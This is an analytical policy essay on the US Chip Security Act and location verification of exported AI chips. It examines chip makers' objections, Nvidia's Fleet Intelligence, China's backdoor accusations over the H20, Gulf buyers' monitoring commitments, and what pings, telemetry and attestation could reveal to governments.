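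Reber also accepted some forms of monitoring. He did not count software that lets phone owners find or wipe a lost handset as a backdoor, because it is optional and the user controls it. By that standard, the same location software is acceptable if a customer chooses it but not if a government imposes it, so his argument is as much about control as about engineering. The makers also object to location checks on security grounds. Hoefer warned that a system recording the whereabouts of advanced chips could expose sensitive sites, and TechNet has raised concerns about data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over data within its borders.

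The makers have offered few specifics on cost. The SIA described the security features as "complex, costly, and unproven", and the July 2025 letter predicted steep costs, but neither gave a figure. Hoefer was more concrete, arguing that honest companies would pay to install the system and investigate false alarms, while smugglers would find ways around it. Shao (2026), in a law-journal note, argued that the bill's ambiguous wording and lack of enforcement mechanisms could leave it unable to stop smuggling while harming American chip makers. For Nvidia, at least, the running costs cannot be prohibitive, since it gives its own monitoring service away. Lost sales could cost makers much more, but that depends on whether the prediction about buyers is correct.

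### The prediction that buyers will leave

Before the House committee's vote in March 2026, Mike Flynn of ITI argued in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a government mandate would suggest growing American control over the technology and make foreign customers doubt its privacy and reliability. He accepted that companies might have "valid commercial reasons" to verify where chips are. ITI (2025) had told congressional leaders that Chinese makers would respond to a mandate by advertising their chips as "tracking-free". Buyers would then have to choose between a faster American chip and a Chinese one that they might consider more private.

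As evidence, Flynn cited countries that were replacing American software with open-source programs and others that had banned certain American products from government use. In June he told senators that the European Union was considering a proposal, prompted by fears of an American "kill switch", to assess its reliance on foreign cloud services. About three-quarters of the American semiconductor industry's sales in 2023 were abroad, according to *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of chips, but it explains why the industry takes the risk seriously.

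These examples show that foreign governments are wary of American technology, but they concern software and cloud services, and the wariness arose without any law on chip location. They do not show how many buyers would give up a better chip to avoid a location check. Flynn himself called the foreign concerns "unfounded". A company can still lose a contract over an unfounded fear, but it can try to ease the fear, for instance by letting customers inspect the code, as Nvidia does with Fleet Intelligence.

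Flynn had a more specific complaint about "workload verification", which the March text still raised as a possibility. He argued that even mentioning it would alarm governments and companies in friendly countries. The June amendment dropped the idea, but ITI still asked Congress in early September to remove the Chip Security Act and two other export bills from the defence legislation. Anthropic, the AI developer that makes Claude, supported all three bills and left ITI over its campaign, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The split partly follows commercial interests. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and gains if they have fewer chips, whereas a chip maker sees foreign AI developers as customers.

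ITI would rather BIS got more staff and money. In June it backed a $215 million increase, which would raise the bureau's budget by about 90 per cent. BIS needs the money with or without a mandate, because someone has to investigate the chips that fail a check. But extra inspectors alone would not have exposed the alleged replicas in the Super Micro case.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes a broader argument that covers China itself. Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and train engineers to use it, which makes switching expensive. If Washington cuts them off, they must make Chinese chips work instead, and Huawei gains customers, income and better software that help it compete in other countries. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States is best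 served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. ITI went further in its 2025 letter, describing the surge in Chinese chip production as a direct reaction to American export controls.

Beijing's behaviour weakens this argument. China's restrictions on H20 imports suggest that its government is trying to avoid dependence even when American chips are available. The argument may work better in countries that have no large chip industry to protect. Even there, it is an argument against refusing sales. A mandatory location check would still allow a sale to a Malaysian buyer, so the argument counts against the mandate only if the mandate drives that buyer away.

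The argument also applies to smuggled Nvidia chips, which keep Chinese developers on CUDA just as legal ones do. A company that believes it benefits when Chinese developers use its platform therefore has less reason to fear diversion than a government that believes the opposite. Huang does not draw that conclusion, and he told the committee that diversion "is not acceptable and will not be tolerated".

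### What a maker gains from finding a smuggled chip

A chip maker keeps the money from a sale even if a reseller later moves the chip from Malaysia to Shenzhen. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that this explains the industry's resistance, since companies profit from every chip sold, wherever it ends up. But this argument overstates what makers gain from smuggling when chips are scarce, because a company that can sell its entire output to lawful customers earns little extra when some of it goes to smugglers.

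A chip maker earns nothing by detecting diverted chips, and the feature that detects them may lose it sales. If a maker has $10 billion of foreign sales and loses 1 per cent of them because some customers distrust a location check, it gives up $100 million in revenue. If the feature has a security flaw, customers will blame the maker, even if Congress required the feature.

A maker's liability when a reseller diverts chips depends on what the maker knew, and regular location reports would make it much harder for the maker to plead ignorance. The maker would have to decide how to treat every chip that stopped reporting, including those in broken servers, and prosecutors could later ask why it had kept supplying a customer whose chips had stopped responding. A company might reasonably prefer not to collect this information until the government has explained how the company must act on it.

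Political pressure has changed part of this calculation. In May 2025, Fortune reported, Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion and that buyers "monitor themselves very carefully" because they wanted to keep buying from Nvidia. By December 2026 he had conceded that smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia chips to China, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. House members questioned him in private for more than 11 hours two days before a public Senate hearing. At that hearing, Senator Tim Scott asked whether companies like Nvidia could hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Failing to detect diversion was now hurting Nvidia politically, even if it had profited from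 selling the diverted chips.

### Fleet Intelligence, from option to requirement

Nvidia announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. It presented the software as a way to run a data centre better. The uses it listed, according to PC Guide, included spotting surges in power demand, finding hot spots before they slow or age the chips, checking that servers have consistent settings, and identifying parts that are about to fail. These are good reasons for a company with thousands of GPUs to install monitoring software, even if the company has no interest in export controls.

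Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* explained that the readings go to a cloud service hosted by Nvidia, so Nvidia also receives information about the customer's machines. A customer who objects can use Data Center GPU Manager, an older Nvidia tool for local diagnostics, but it doesn't show the whole fleet in one place, according to TechSpot.

Location was part of the project early on, although Nvidia gave it much less prominence. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a December 2025 Reuters report carried by The Standard, described a version that would use communication delays, as a ping check does, to indicate which country a chip was in. Customers would have been free to decline it, and a smuggler would not install it. TechSpot doubted that an optional tool would do much against smuggling.

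On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neocloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies, such as Megaspeed, that mainly rent out GPUs. Nvidia now described the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a substantial trial, though Megaspeed alone had imported more GPUs than that.

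| Arrangement | Who decides | Whose chips it covers | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence as an option | The operator | Operators who sign up | The operator and Nvidia |
| Nvidia's November 2026 requirement | Nvidia | Neoclouds outside the United States | The operator and Nvidia, with BIS able to audit |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | The Commerce Department | Exported data-centre chips, from any maker the rules cover | Depends on the method; Commerce could keep a central record |

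The announcement came the day before Huang's closed-door House interview, so Nvidia had an obvious political reason to make it. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) lists other pressures at the time, including new rules on remote access and calls for restrictions in the defence bill. Whatever its motive, Nvidia has weakened two of the industry's claims. It probably would not require its customers to use a tool it thought was unworkable. It is also asking foreign companies to accept monitoring for the benefit of an American agency, which is close to what ITI predicted would drive buyers away.

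If the neoclouds accept the requirement, that will be only weak evidence against ITI's prediction, because they depend on a steady supply of GPUs, mostly from Nvidia, and have little bargaining power. A government buying chips for its own ministries might react differently. Nvidia has also avoided the harder cases for now, because the announced requirement does not cover American cloud companies' foreign sites or foreign firms that buy chips for their own use.

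### Why offer an option and oppose a duty

A chip maker rarely loses a sale by offering location software as an option. A customer who wants the software's help with overheating can install it, while one who distrusts it can leave it out and still buy the chip. Under a mandate, the distrustful customer has to accept the location check or go to another supplier. A maker can therefore believe that the software works, sell it on its merits and still oppose a law that requires it.

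The maker also keeps control of an optional feature. It can delay the release, fix a fault, exempt a valued customer or withdraw the feature. If the Commerce Department has written the feature into a rule, the maker needs the department's permission for some of these decisions. Customers may also see Nvidia's request for data to find failing GPUs as part of a service, but if the US government requires the same data, they may reasonably wonder what it will ask for next.

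Foster has given the makers some grounds for that worry. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop them from starting up without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require anything of the kind. But in November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that he planned stricter legislation for the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The legislation would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and a system would verify that licence before the chip could connect. His plan is not law, and the June text would not help him to enact it. Still, a maker who warns customers that location checks could lead to control over a chip's operation can now cite a sponsor of the bill who wants that control.

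An optional service misses smugglers because only honest operators sign up. This matters less as more honest operators join. If nearly all of them reported their chips' locations, BIS could concentrate on the remaining sites, much as it could under a mandate. Fleet Intelligence, at 100,000 GPUs, is still far from that level of coverage. Nvidia could increase coverage by extending the November requirement to more customers, but each extension would make the service less voluntary and revive ITI's objections to a law.

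Nvidia's announcement leaves its view of a mandate unclear. The company supports legislation to authorise the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules, but offers only to work with Congress and the administration on smuggling. Huang told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone, which is a reason for government involvement but not an endorsement of the Chip Security Act.

### One rule for every American maker

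A mandate could help Nvidia in one respect, because a company that adds an unpopular feature alone can lose customers to rivals that don't. In a hypothetical case, ten of Nvidia's 100 foreign customers dislike location checks enough to leave. All ten would accept AMD's chips instead, but only two would accept Huawei's. If Nvidia alone adds the check, it loses all ten to AMD. If the law requires both Nvidia and AMD to add it, two go to Huawei and the other eight stay with Nvidia.

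These invented numbers show why American makers' interests may differ. The common rule reduces Nvidia's loss from ten customers to two. AMD loses the chance to gain those ten and may lose some of its own customers to Huawei. If Nvidia alone added the check, all ten would stay with an American supplier, so the common rule is worse for the American industry as a whole. An association that represents both companies therefore has a reason to oppose the mandate, even if it would protect Nvidia from AMD. Nvidia would do better still if no company had to add the check.

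Supporters dispute that a mandate would only drive customers away. The six shipment-tracking companies that wrote to Congress in June argued that stronger verification would reassure customers and so make American chip makers more competitive, NBC News reported. A law could also grant faster licences to every maker whose chips carry the check, which Nvidia cannot obtain by acting alone. But the June text does not provide for this, so for now makers would risk losing customers with only the hope of faster licences in return.

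## Why buyers and their governments refuse or accept monitoring

Events in China have partly tested the makers' prediction about foreign customers. The authorities there turned against an Nvidia chip after American lawmakers proposed a location feature for future exports. In the Gulf, two companies accepted American security and reporting conditions to buy better chips, and one offered to verify the chips' locations itself.

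### The H20 and the Chinese regulator

The Chip Security Act attracted almost no press attention when Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, according to Asia Times. In mid-July the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security published an article warning about backdoors that foreign makers might build into chips, devices or software, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports. The ministry said makers could use these backdoors to switch on cameras and microphones or to collect data, and it suggested using Chinese chips and operating systems for the most confidential posts. Two days later the White House released its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification.

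China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia on 31 July. It alleged "serious security issues" in the company's chips and noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. It also cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia could track chips and shut them down remotely. The CAC required Nvidia to explain the backdoor risks in its H20 chip and submit supporting documents.

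English versions of the experts' claim differ on whether Nvidia could build tracking into its chips or had already done so. In the Geopolitechs translation, Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technologies "are already mature". A news report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, says the experts revealed that the chips "have location tracking". Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, also took the regulator to mean technology that Nvidia had developed.

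The CAC cited three laws. The Cybersecurity Law lets officials summon a network operator when they find a significant security risk, and the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law give them similar powers over companies that process data. These powers apply only loosely to a chip maker like Nvidia, because its Chinese customers run the networks and process the data. A summons is not a penalty, and Geopolitechs puts the maximum company fine at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000.

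A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious than the H20 summons. The CAC opened one into Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023, and announced seven weeks later that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains, and other Chinese companies became wary of them too. The H20 summons did not start a review, but Nvidia's customers knew that one might follow.

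Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". That wording did not cover a chip that only reports its location. According to Caixin Global (2025), Nvidia also said that building tracking and remote shutdown into a chip would undermine trust.

On 1 August a commentary called "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" appeared, and news organisations around the world attributed it to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Media Project found that the newspaper had never printed it and that one of the paper's commentary editors had posted it on a *People's Daily* social media account, in a chatty style and with a video. China Media Project interprets it as an attack designed to spread online, with less authority than a printed commentary. On 10 August an account linked to the state broadcaster went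 further than the regulator and claimed that Nvidia chips could perform a "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media*.

Alongside the public criticism, Chinese authorities had spent several weeks privately sending companies notices that discouraged use of the H20, especially for government or national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

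The regulator's announcement included no chip analysis, firmware sample or record of a suspicious signal. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, pointed to this lack of detail and doubted that Nvidia had built in a deliberate backdoor, in remarks that a reader posted under Schneier's article. The tracking claim had more support than the shutdown claim, given what Foster and independent experts had said Nvidia could do. But they had not shown that the H20 was reporting its location or that anyone could switch it off.

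The H20 therefore lost favour over functions that Nvidia said it did not have and that no law required. The bill had not advanced since its introduction, but *China's Nvidia pushback is only just beginning*, a Reuters commentary in the Daily Star, traced the summons to Washington's plan for location checks. A maker can start to lose trust over a monitoring feature as soon as politicians propose it.

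### What a buyer cannot check

The Chinese objection is strongest on verification, because Nvidia can demonstrate that a chip does what the company promises, but no practical test can show that it does nothing else. Asia Times reports that Zhou Hongyi, chair of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, warned that someone could plant malicious code while a chip is being made, packaged or tested, and that users would struggle to find it. Another commentator pointed out that Nvidia's chips have private, encrypted data areas. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested grinding down sample chips layer by layer and comparing them with known good ones. That might expose an added circuit, but the buyer would need a reference chip it could trust, and a later firmware update could add a function without changing any circuit.

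A buyer that can't rule out a hidden function has to estimate how likely one is, and a public proposal in the supplier's home country can change that estimate. As an invented example, suppose a remote shutdown would cost a Chinese bank $2 billion, while choosing a slower domestic chip over Nvidia's would cost it $50 million in lost performance. If the bank puts the chance of a shutdown at 1 per cent, its expected loss from a shutdown is $20 million and the Nvidia chip is the better choice. If news from Washington raises the bank's estimate to 5 per cent, the expected loss is $100 million and the domestic chip is better, even though nobody has found a backdoor.

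Chinese officials also had reason to worry about controls on how a chip runs, not just about location, because Cotton's original bill and Foster's public remarks had both raised the prospect of such controls. A buyer could believe Nvidia's denial about the H20 and still fear what a future law might make the company add. The US government had reasoned similarly about Huawei, whose routers it banned in 2019 over fears of backdoors.

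But this caution would justify refusing almost any foreign chip, even if no one had proposed a location check. Buyers also have some protection, because a data centre can block its servers' outside connections. A hidden function would then have no obvious way to report or receive a shutdown command. Blocking would be inconvenient for a company that sells cloud services, but a ministry or military laboratory might do it anyway.

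### Security or industrial policy

The competing explanation is that the security complaint gave Beijing a respectable reason to steer buyers towards Chinese chips. When sales resumed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that the H20 was not advanced and that selling it could help limit Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reports that scepticism about the chip surged afterwards. The state broadcaster's account also complained that the H20 was technologically unimpressive and bad for the environment, which are objections unrelated to a backdoor. Caixin Global reported that the H20's return had prompted Chinese firms to form alliances to compete with Nvidia.

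Both explanations predict some restrictions, but they differ on where the restrictions would fall and what would end them. A government worried about remote control would restrict the most sensitive users first, regardless of how many chips Chinese factories could supply. It would also tell Nvidia what evidence it wanted and relax the rules if the company provided it. A government protecting its own chip makers would adjust imports according to the supply of domestic chips, and evidence from Nvidia would not change its policy.

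The August 2025 notices fit the security explanation fairly well, since they were strictest about government work, but later events fit it less well. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that by August 2026 China had admitted some H200s, a more powerful model, for ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licences. Each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. A hidden shutdown function would threaten a Chinese company's servers in Malaysia as much as those in Shenzhen, but keeping the chips abroad leaves more of the home market to Chinese makers.

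Procurement records showed in November 2026 that a Chinese university with close ties to military research had bought H200s, according to Leong's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University* (2026). When a reporter asked about the purchase, China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the specific situation, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretning national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). The purchase suggests that fear of a backdoor had not stopped demand, even among sensitive users. It does not show what the government believes, because the university may have isolated the chips from outside networks or ignored official advice.

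Beijing has another motive for opposing location checks, because Chinese AI developers rely heavily on smuggled chips and a working check would make that supply harder to renew. Official criticism has since broadened. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to put the Chip Security Act and two other measures into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In November a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called a new American licensing rule "typical economic coercion" and an attempt to apply American law abroad. His remarks in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) do not mention backdoors.

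Industrial policy seems to explain more of China's conduct since 2025 than the American bill does, though the bill probably determined when the complaint came and how officials worded it. The H20 case is therefore weaker evidence for ITI's prediction that a mandate would drive buyers away. If China is reducing its dependence on Nvidia anyway, dropping the location check would not bring those sales back. The case is also little help in predicting how a buyer would respond if it had no domestic chipmaker like Huawei to protect.

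### Worries about dependence elsewhere

The best-known recent disputes in Europe and India over foreign control of technology have concerned software and online services. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague lost access to his Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States sanctioned him, although Microsoft denied cutting off the court itself. That July, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara sued. The EU proposal that ITI's Mike Flynn described to senators also concerned cloud services.

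None of these cases involved a chip. Microsoft can end an email service because it runs the servers, but Nvidia can shut down a GPU it has delivered only if someone has built in that function and the chip can receive the command. Still, European and Indian officials have seen an American company withdraw a service its customers depended on, so they may be slow to accept assurances that a location check will never become anything more.

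Malaysia's statements about chips concern smuggling more than surveillance. Its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said in March 2025 that Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. In July Malaysia began requiring permits for the export and transit of high-performance American AI chips. The government had accepted monitoring of the trade, but the permits left it to Malaysian officials and did not require the chips to send information to anyone.

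The November 2026 rule that Guo criticised could affect whether data-centre operators in the region accept monitoring. It requires American licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, on the grounds that chips sent there are at high risk of diversion to China. An operator in Kuala Lumpur that needs a licence has more reason to offer proof of where its chips are than one that can buy freely, but also more reason to resent the United States for demanding it.

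Under the Cloud Act of 2018, American investigators can require companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to hand over customer data held abroad. The United Arab Emirates and other countries thought this eroded their control over their own data, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Semafor traces the secure data centres of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to that concern. G42 later presented the same security measures to Washington as a reason to trust it with chips.

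Emirati officials' complaints about the chips have mainly been about access. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* found that they accepted the national-security reason for American export controls but were frustrated by how Washington applied them and by the category it had put their country in.

### What the Gulf buyers agreed to

The United States attached conditions to chip sales in the Gulf well before the large approvals of November 2025. Verdict reported that an earlier licence for a Microsoft site in the UAE required the company to keep out people from countries under American arms embargoes and people on BIS lists. In October 2025 Washington approved further exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, and only after the UAE had agreed to invest in the United States.

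G42 did not benefit from that decision, and it responded by advertising its security. The company had cut ties with Chinese firms in November 2023. It told Semafor that its safeguards could give "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse". Its UAE data centres use only Western hardware, keep computing equipment separate from cameras and cooling systems, and do not employ Chinese nationals. G42 also collects detailed telemetry, partly to detect customers whose use of computing power suggests they are training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

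The Commerce Department then approved chip exports to G42 and the Saudi company Humain on 19 November. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said BIS would monitor compliance with the security and reporting requirements. BIS was still discussing those requirements with the companies when the department announced the approvals. The statement did not specify how often the companies would have to report, what data they would provide or whether American officials would inspect the sites. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* called on the department to publish the requirements so that other buyers would know what to prepare for.

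In February 2026, G42 announced plans for a system, which it called a common operating picture, to verify the location and physical control of its American chips and show continuously who was authorised to use them. The company also planned to track computing work cryptographically, down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026) described the plan as an attempt to ease American fears that China could obtain advanced technology through the Gulf. It also reported that Jacob Helberg, an under-secretary at the State Department, said the approach could be "unprecedented".

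This offer went well beyond the location check in the Chip Security Act. It resembled the "workload verification" that Flynn had expected to alarm friendly countries, but a company in one of those countries had volunteered it. The offer was still a plan. After the two governments met in late March, the State Department said G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also said the UAE would continue to receive American AI chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

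In July the Commerce Department relaxed the terms. Its rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), gave UAE government agencies and approved companies access to advanced chips without a licence. The approved companies included G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42. According to the law firm Steptoe, their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives further notice. Under the rule, they must apply to keep their approval if they have not become American companies by then.

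| Approval | Who could receive chips | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier licence for a UAE site | Microsoft | Keep out people from arms-embargoed countries or on BIS lists |
| October 2025 | American companies in the UAE | Emirati investment in the United States |
| November 2025 | G42 and Humain, up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents each | Unpublished security and reporting rules; continuing BIS monitoring |
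| July 2026 | UAE government, G42, Core42 and listed American companies | No chip licence; restrictions on certain users and uses still apply |

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the July rule freed G42 from the security conditions on its earlier shipments. The rule also removed limits on remote use of UAE data centres from China, because those limits were terms of export licences that G42 no longer needs. Core42's chief executive disagreed about the effect, saying the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The rule did not give Saudi Arabia the same status.

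### Why they accepted

G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year in earlier talks, and Humain had announced a plan for 600,000 over three years. The November approvals gave each Gulf company only a fraction of what it wanted. Since orders on that scale were waiting for a decision in Washington, reporting duties were a minor burden compared with the chips the companies stood to gain.

G42 also had few ways to avoid American conditions. It had been developing relationships with AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, but all three are American, so buying from them would not have freed it from American export controls. Buying Chinese chips would have done so, but G42 had already made its business depend on the alliance with Washington, and using Chinese chips would have confirmed the suspicions that were delaying its licences.

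G42's control over the monitoring probably made it easier to accept. G42 would own its common operating picture, run it in its own data centres and share information with regulators through agreed channels. A ping check under the Chip Security Act might instead send signed replies to a server that the buyer does not control and put the results in an American government record. The Gulf case shows that a buyer will report on its chips in return for access, but the same buyer might not welcome a reporting function run by somebody else.

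It is harder to say how much the monitoring helped G42 win approval. Before it authorised the November sales, the Commerce Department had pressed the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges, according to Just Security. The sales also came after Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman, had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The July rule cites the UAE's export-control system, its cooperation with an American export-control officer stationed there, military ties, Emirati support during the war with Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. It does not mention G42's plan to verify chip locations.

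The UAE's conduct suggests that it saw monitoring as something it had to accept to get chips, since its companies took access on easier terms when Washington offered it. G42 might still build the system to reassure American customers or to sell the design to other countries, as it said it hoped to do. If G42 keeps reporting its chips' locations now that it no longer needs a licence, that will be better evidence that it accepts monitoring willingly than any promise it made while waiting for one.

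## What a government could learn from a monitored chip

G42 proposed to run its own monitoring and choose what to share with regulators, but most buyers would have less control. A buyer's exposure depends on what the chip sends in normal use, what a later software update could make it send, and what a government can order the maker to hand over or install. Supporters of the Chip Security Act mostly talk about normal use, while Chinese officials worry about updates and government orders.

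### What leaves the data centre

In a ping check, the landmark receives the chip's identity and signed reply and records the time. Like any internet server, it also receives the reply's source network address, which may identify the operator. The check does not reveal the chip's exact location or the data it is processing, as Transformer notes.

A government could learn little from one reply but more from a log of them. Suppose a maker's sales records link 5,000 chips to a Malaysian company, and all 5,000 reply through the same network with similar delays. Anyone with the log and the sales records can tell that the company has a site with about 5,000 chips, roughly where it is and when it came online. If 1,000 of the chips later reply with delays that fit Jakarta, the log shows the move. Weekly pings would be enough for this, and pings every minute would also record every outage and restart.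 Neither schedule would show whether the chips were training a model or sitting idle.

How precisely a government could locate a chip depends on the number of landmarks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says pings can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). A single landmark can do that only for a chip within 80 km that replies in less than 0.8 ms. Estimates of the number of landmarks needed worldwide run from 39 to 500, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). Even 500 landmarks, each covering a separate circle of that radius, would cover only about 7 per cent of the world's land, though operators would place them near data centres and so cover a much larger share of chips. But an export official who only needs to know that a chip in Singapore is not in China can accept a reply of up to 19 ms, and a network built for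 that purpose would give a government much less precise locations for each site.

Telemetry reveals more about a data centre's work than a ping does. In defending the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the data Nvidia already collects is far more invasive, because power use can reveal when a company is training a model. A large training run keeps thousands of GPUs near full load for weeks, with short pauses to save progress, while demand from users of a finished chatbot usually rises and falls with the time of day.

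Someone with those readings could also estimate the size of a training run. Suppose 16,000 H100s run near full load for 40 days (about 3.46 million seconds). Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second and might achieve 40 per cent of that in training:

16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.46 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The 40 per cent figure is a guess and could be well off, but even a rough total would interest an intelligence agency following a rival's AI programme. The estimate works best when the company is not trying to hide anything. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it is difficult to classify a chip's activity from its power consumption when a government is trying to disguise that activity. Telemetry is therefore a poor way to catch someone determined to cheat, though it could still reveal an honest customer's business plans.

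Attestation reveals the chip's identity, firmware version and configuration. The record behind a pass or fail result shows which data centres are running old firmware with known flaws, which would help an attacker choose targets. The measurements are usually hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a longer file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash, though someone who already has the file can recognise the hash.

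| Kind of monitoring | What leaves the site | First recipient | What someone could infer | What it does not contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping check | Chip identity, signed reply, network address; the landmark adds the time | Whoever runs the landmark | Approximate place and size of a site, moves, outages | Workload, model weights, customer data |
| Telemetry | Power, temperature, utilisation, faults, software versions | The maker, if it hosts the service | Size and timing of training runs, spare capacity, failures | Model weights, customer data |
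| Attestation | Chip identity, signed measurements of firmware and configuration | Whoever runs the checking service | Which machines are out of date or altered | Location, model weights, customer data |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. None of these functions is designed to send the weights.

Supporters say the data would stay with companies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund writes that agencies would get no live feed and that companies would notify the authorities only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That description fits the bill's earlier reporting duty fairly well, but it is too reassuring about the June 2026 text posted by the House Rules Committee (2026). The newer text includes a central record at Commerce and may require companies to report any chip whose location they cannot confirm. The government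 could then receive data about an honest buyer whose network had failed, and the text sets no date for deleting the data.

### What an update could change

Modern GPUs run firmware that can be replaced, but only with a version the maker has signed. This blocks firmware from outsiders, but the maker, or anyone who steals or commandeers its signing key, can give the chip new functions. Altered firmware could make a location check report more often or include the chip's load in its reports. It could also read data in the chip's memory, because some of the firmware has very broad access to the hardware.

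Attestation gives the buyer only limited protection against harmful firmware from the maker. It compares the firmware with a list of approved versions that the maker writes. If the maker signed a harmful version and added it to the list, the chip would pass.

The buyer still controls the network, so it can limit what an altered chip sends. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each allowed to send one 256-byte reply an hour, and a model's weights take up one terabyte. Even if malicious firmware filled every reply with stolen weights, copying the whole model would take about 45 years. With a reply every minute, it would take about nine months. A firewall that limits the size and frequency of replies protects a large model quite well. It would not protect an encryption key, which may be only 32 bytes long. Signatures look like random numbers, so firmware could hide a key in one or two of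 them without the buyer noticing.

An Nvidia chip without a location check still runs Nvidia's firmware, so a buyer who refuses the check still faces the risk from updates. The check adds a regular outgoing message that the buyer cannot block without failing the check. That is a small change for a company that already connects its servers to the internet. It would matter much more to a ministry that keeps its servers offline, which would have good reason to ask for site audits instead.

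### What American law can compel

Export law is the most direct route. Existing regulations require exporters to keep records of their transactions for five years and produce them when BIS asks, although those rules were not written for streams of telemetry. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal from the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook for stronger hardware controls, notes that BIS may attach conditions to licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The paper suggests location checks, metering (measuring how much computing a chip does) and "offline licensing", which would tie a chip's operation to a permit. The Chip Security Act would leave those older powers in place, though a court might have to decide how far they reach.

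BIS can also learn a great deal without any monitoring feature. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of 19 November, makes data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use, from its new restriction on data centres that serve Chinese companies. To rely on that exemption, a data centre may have to find out what its customer is doing with the chips, which a ping could not reveal.

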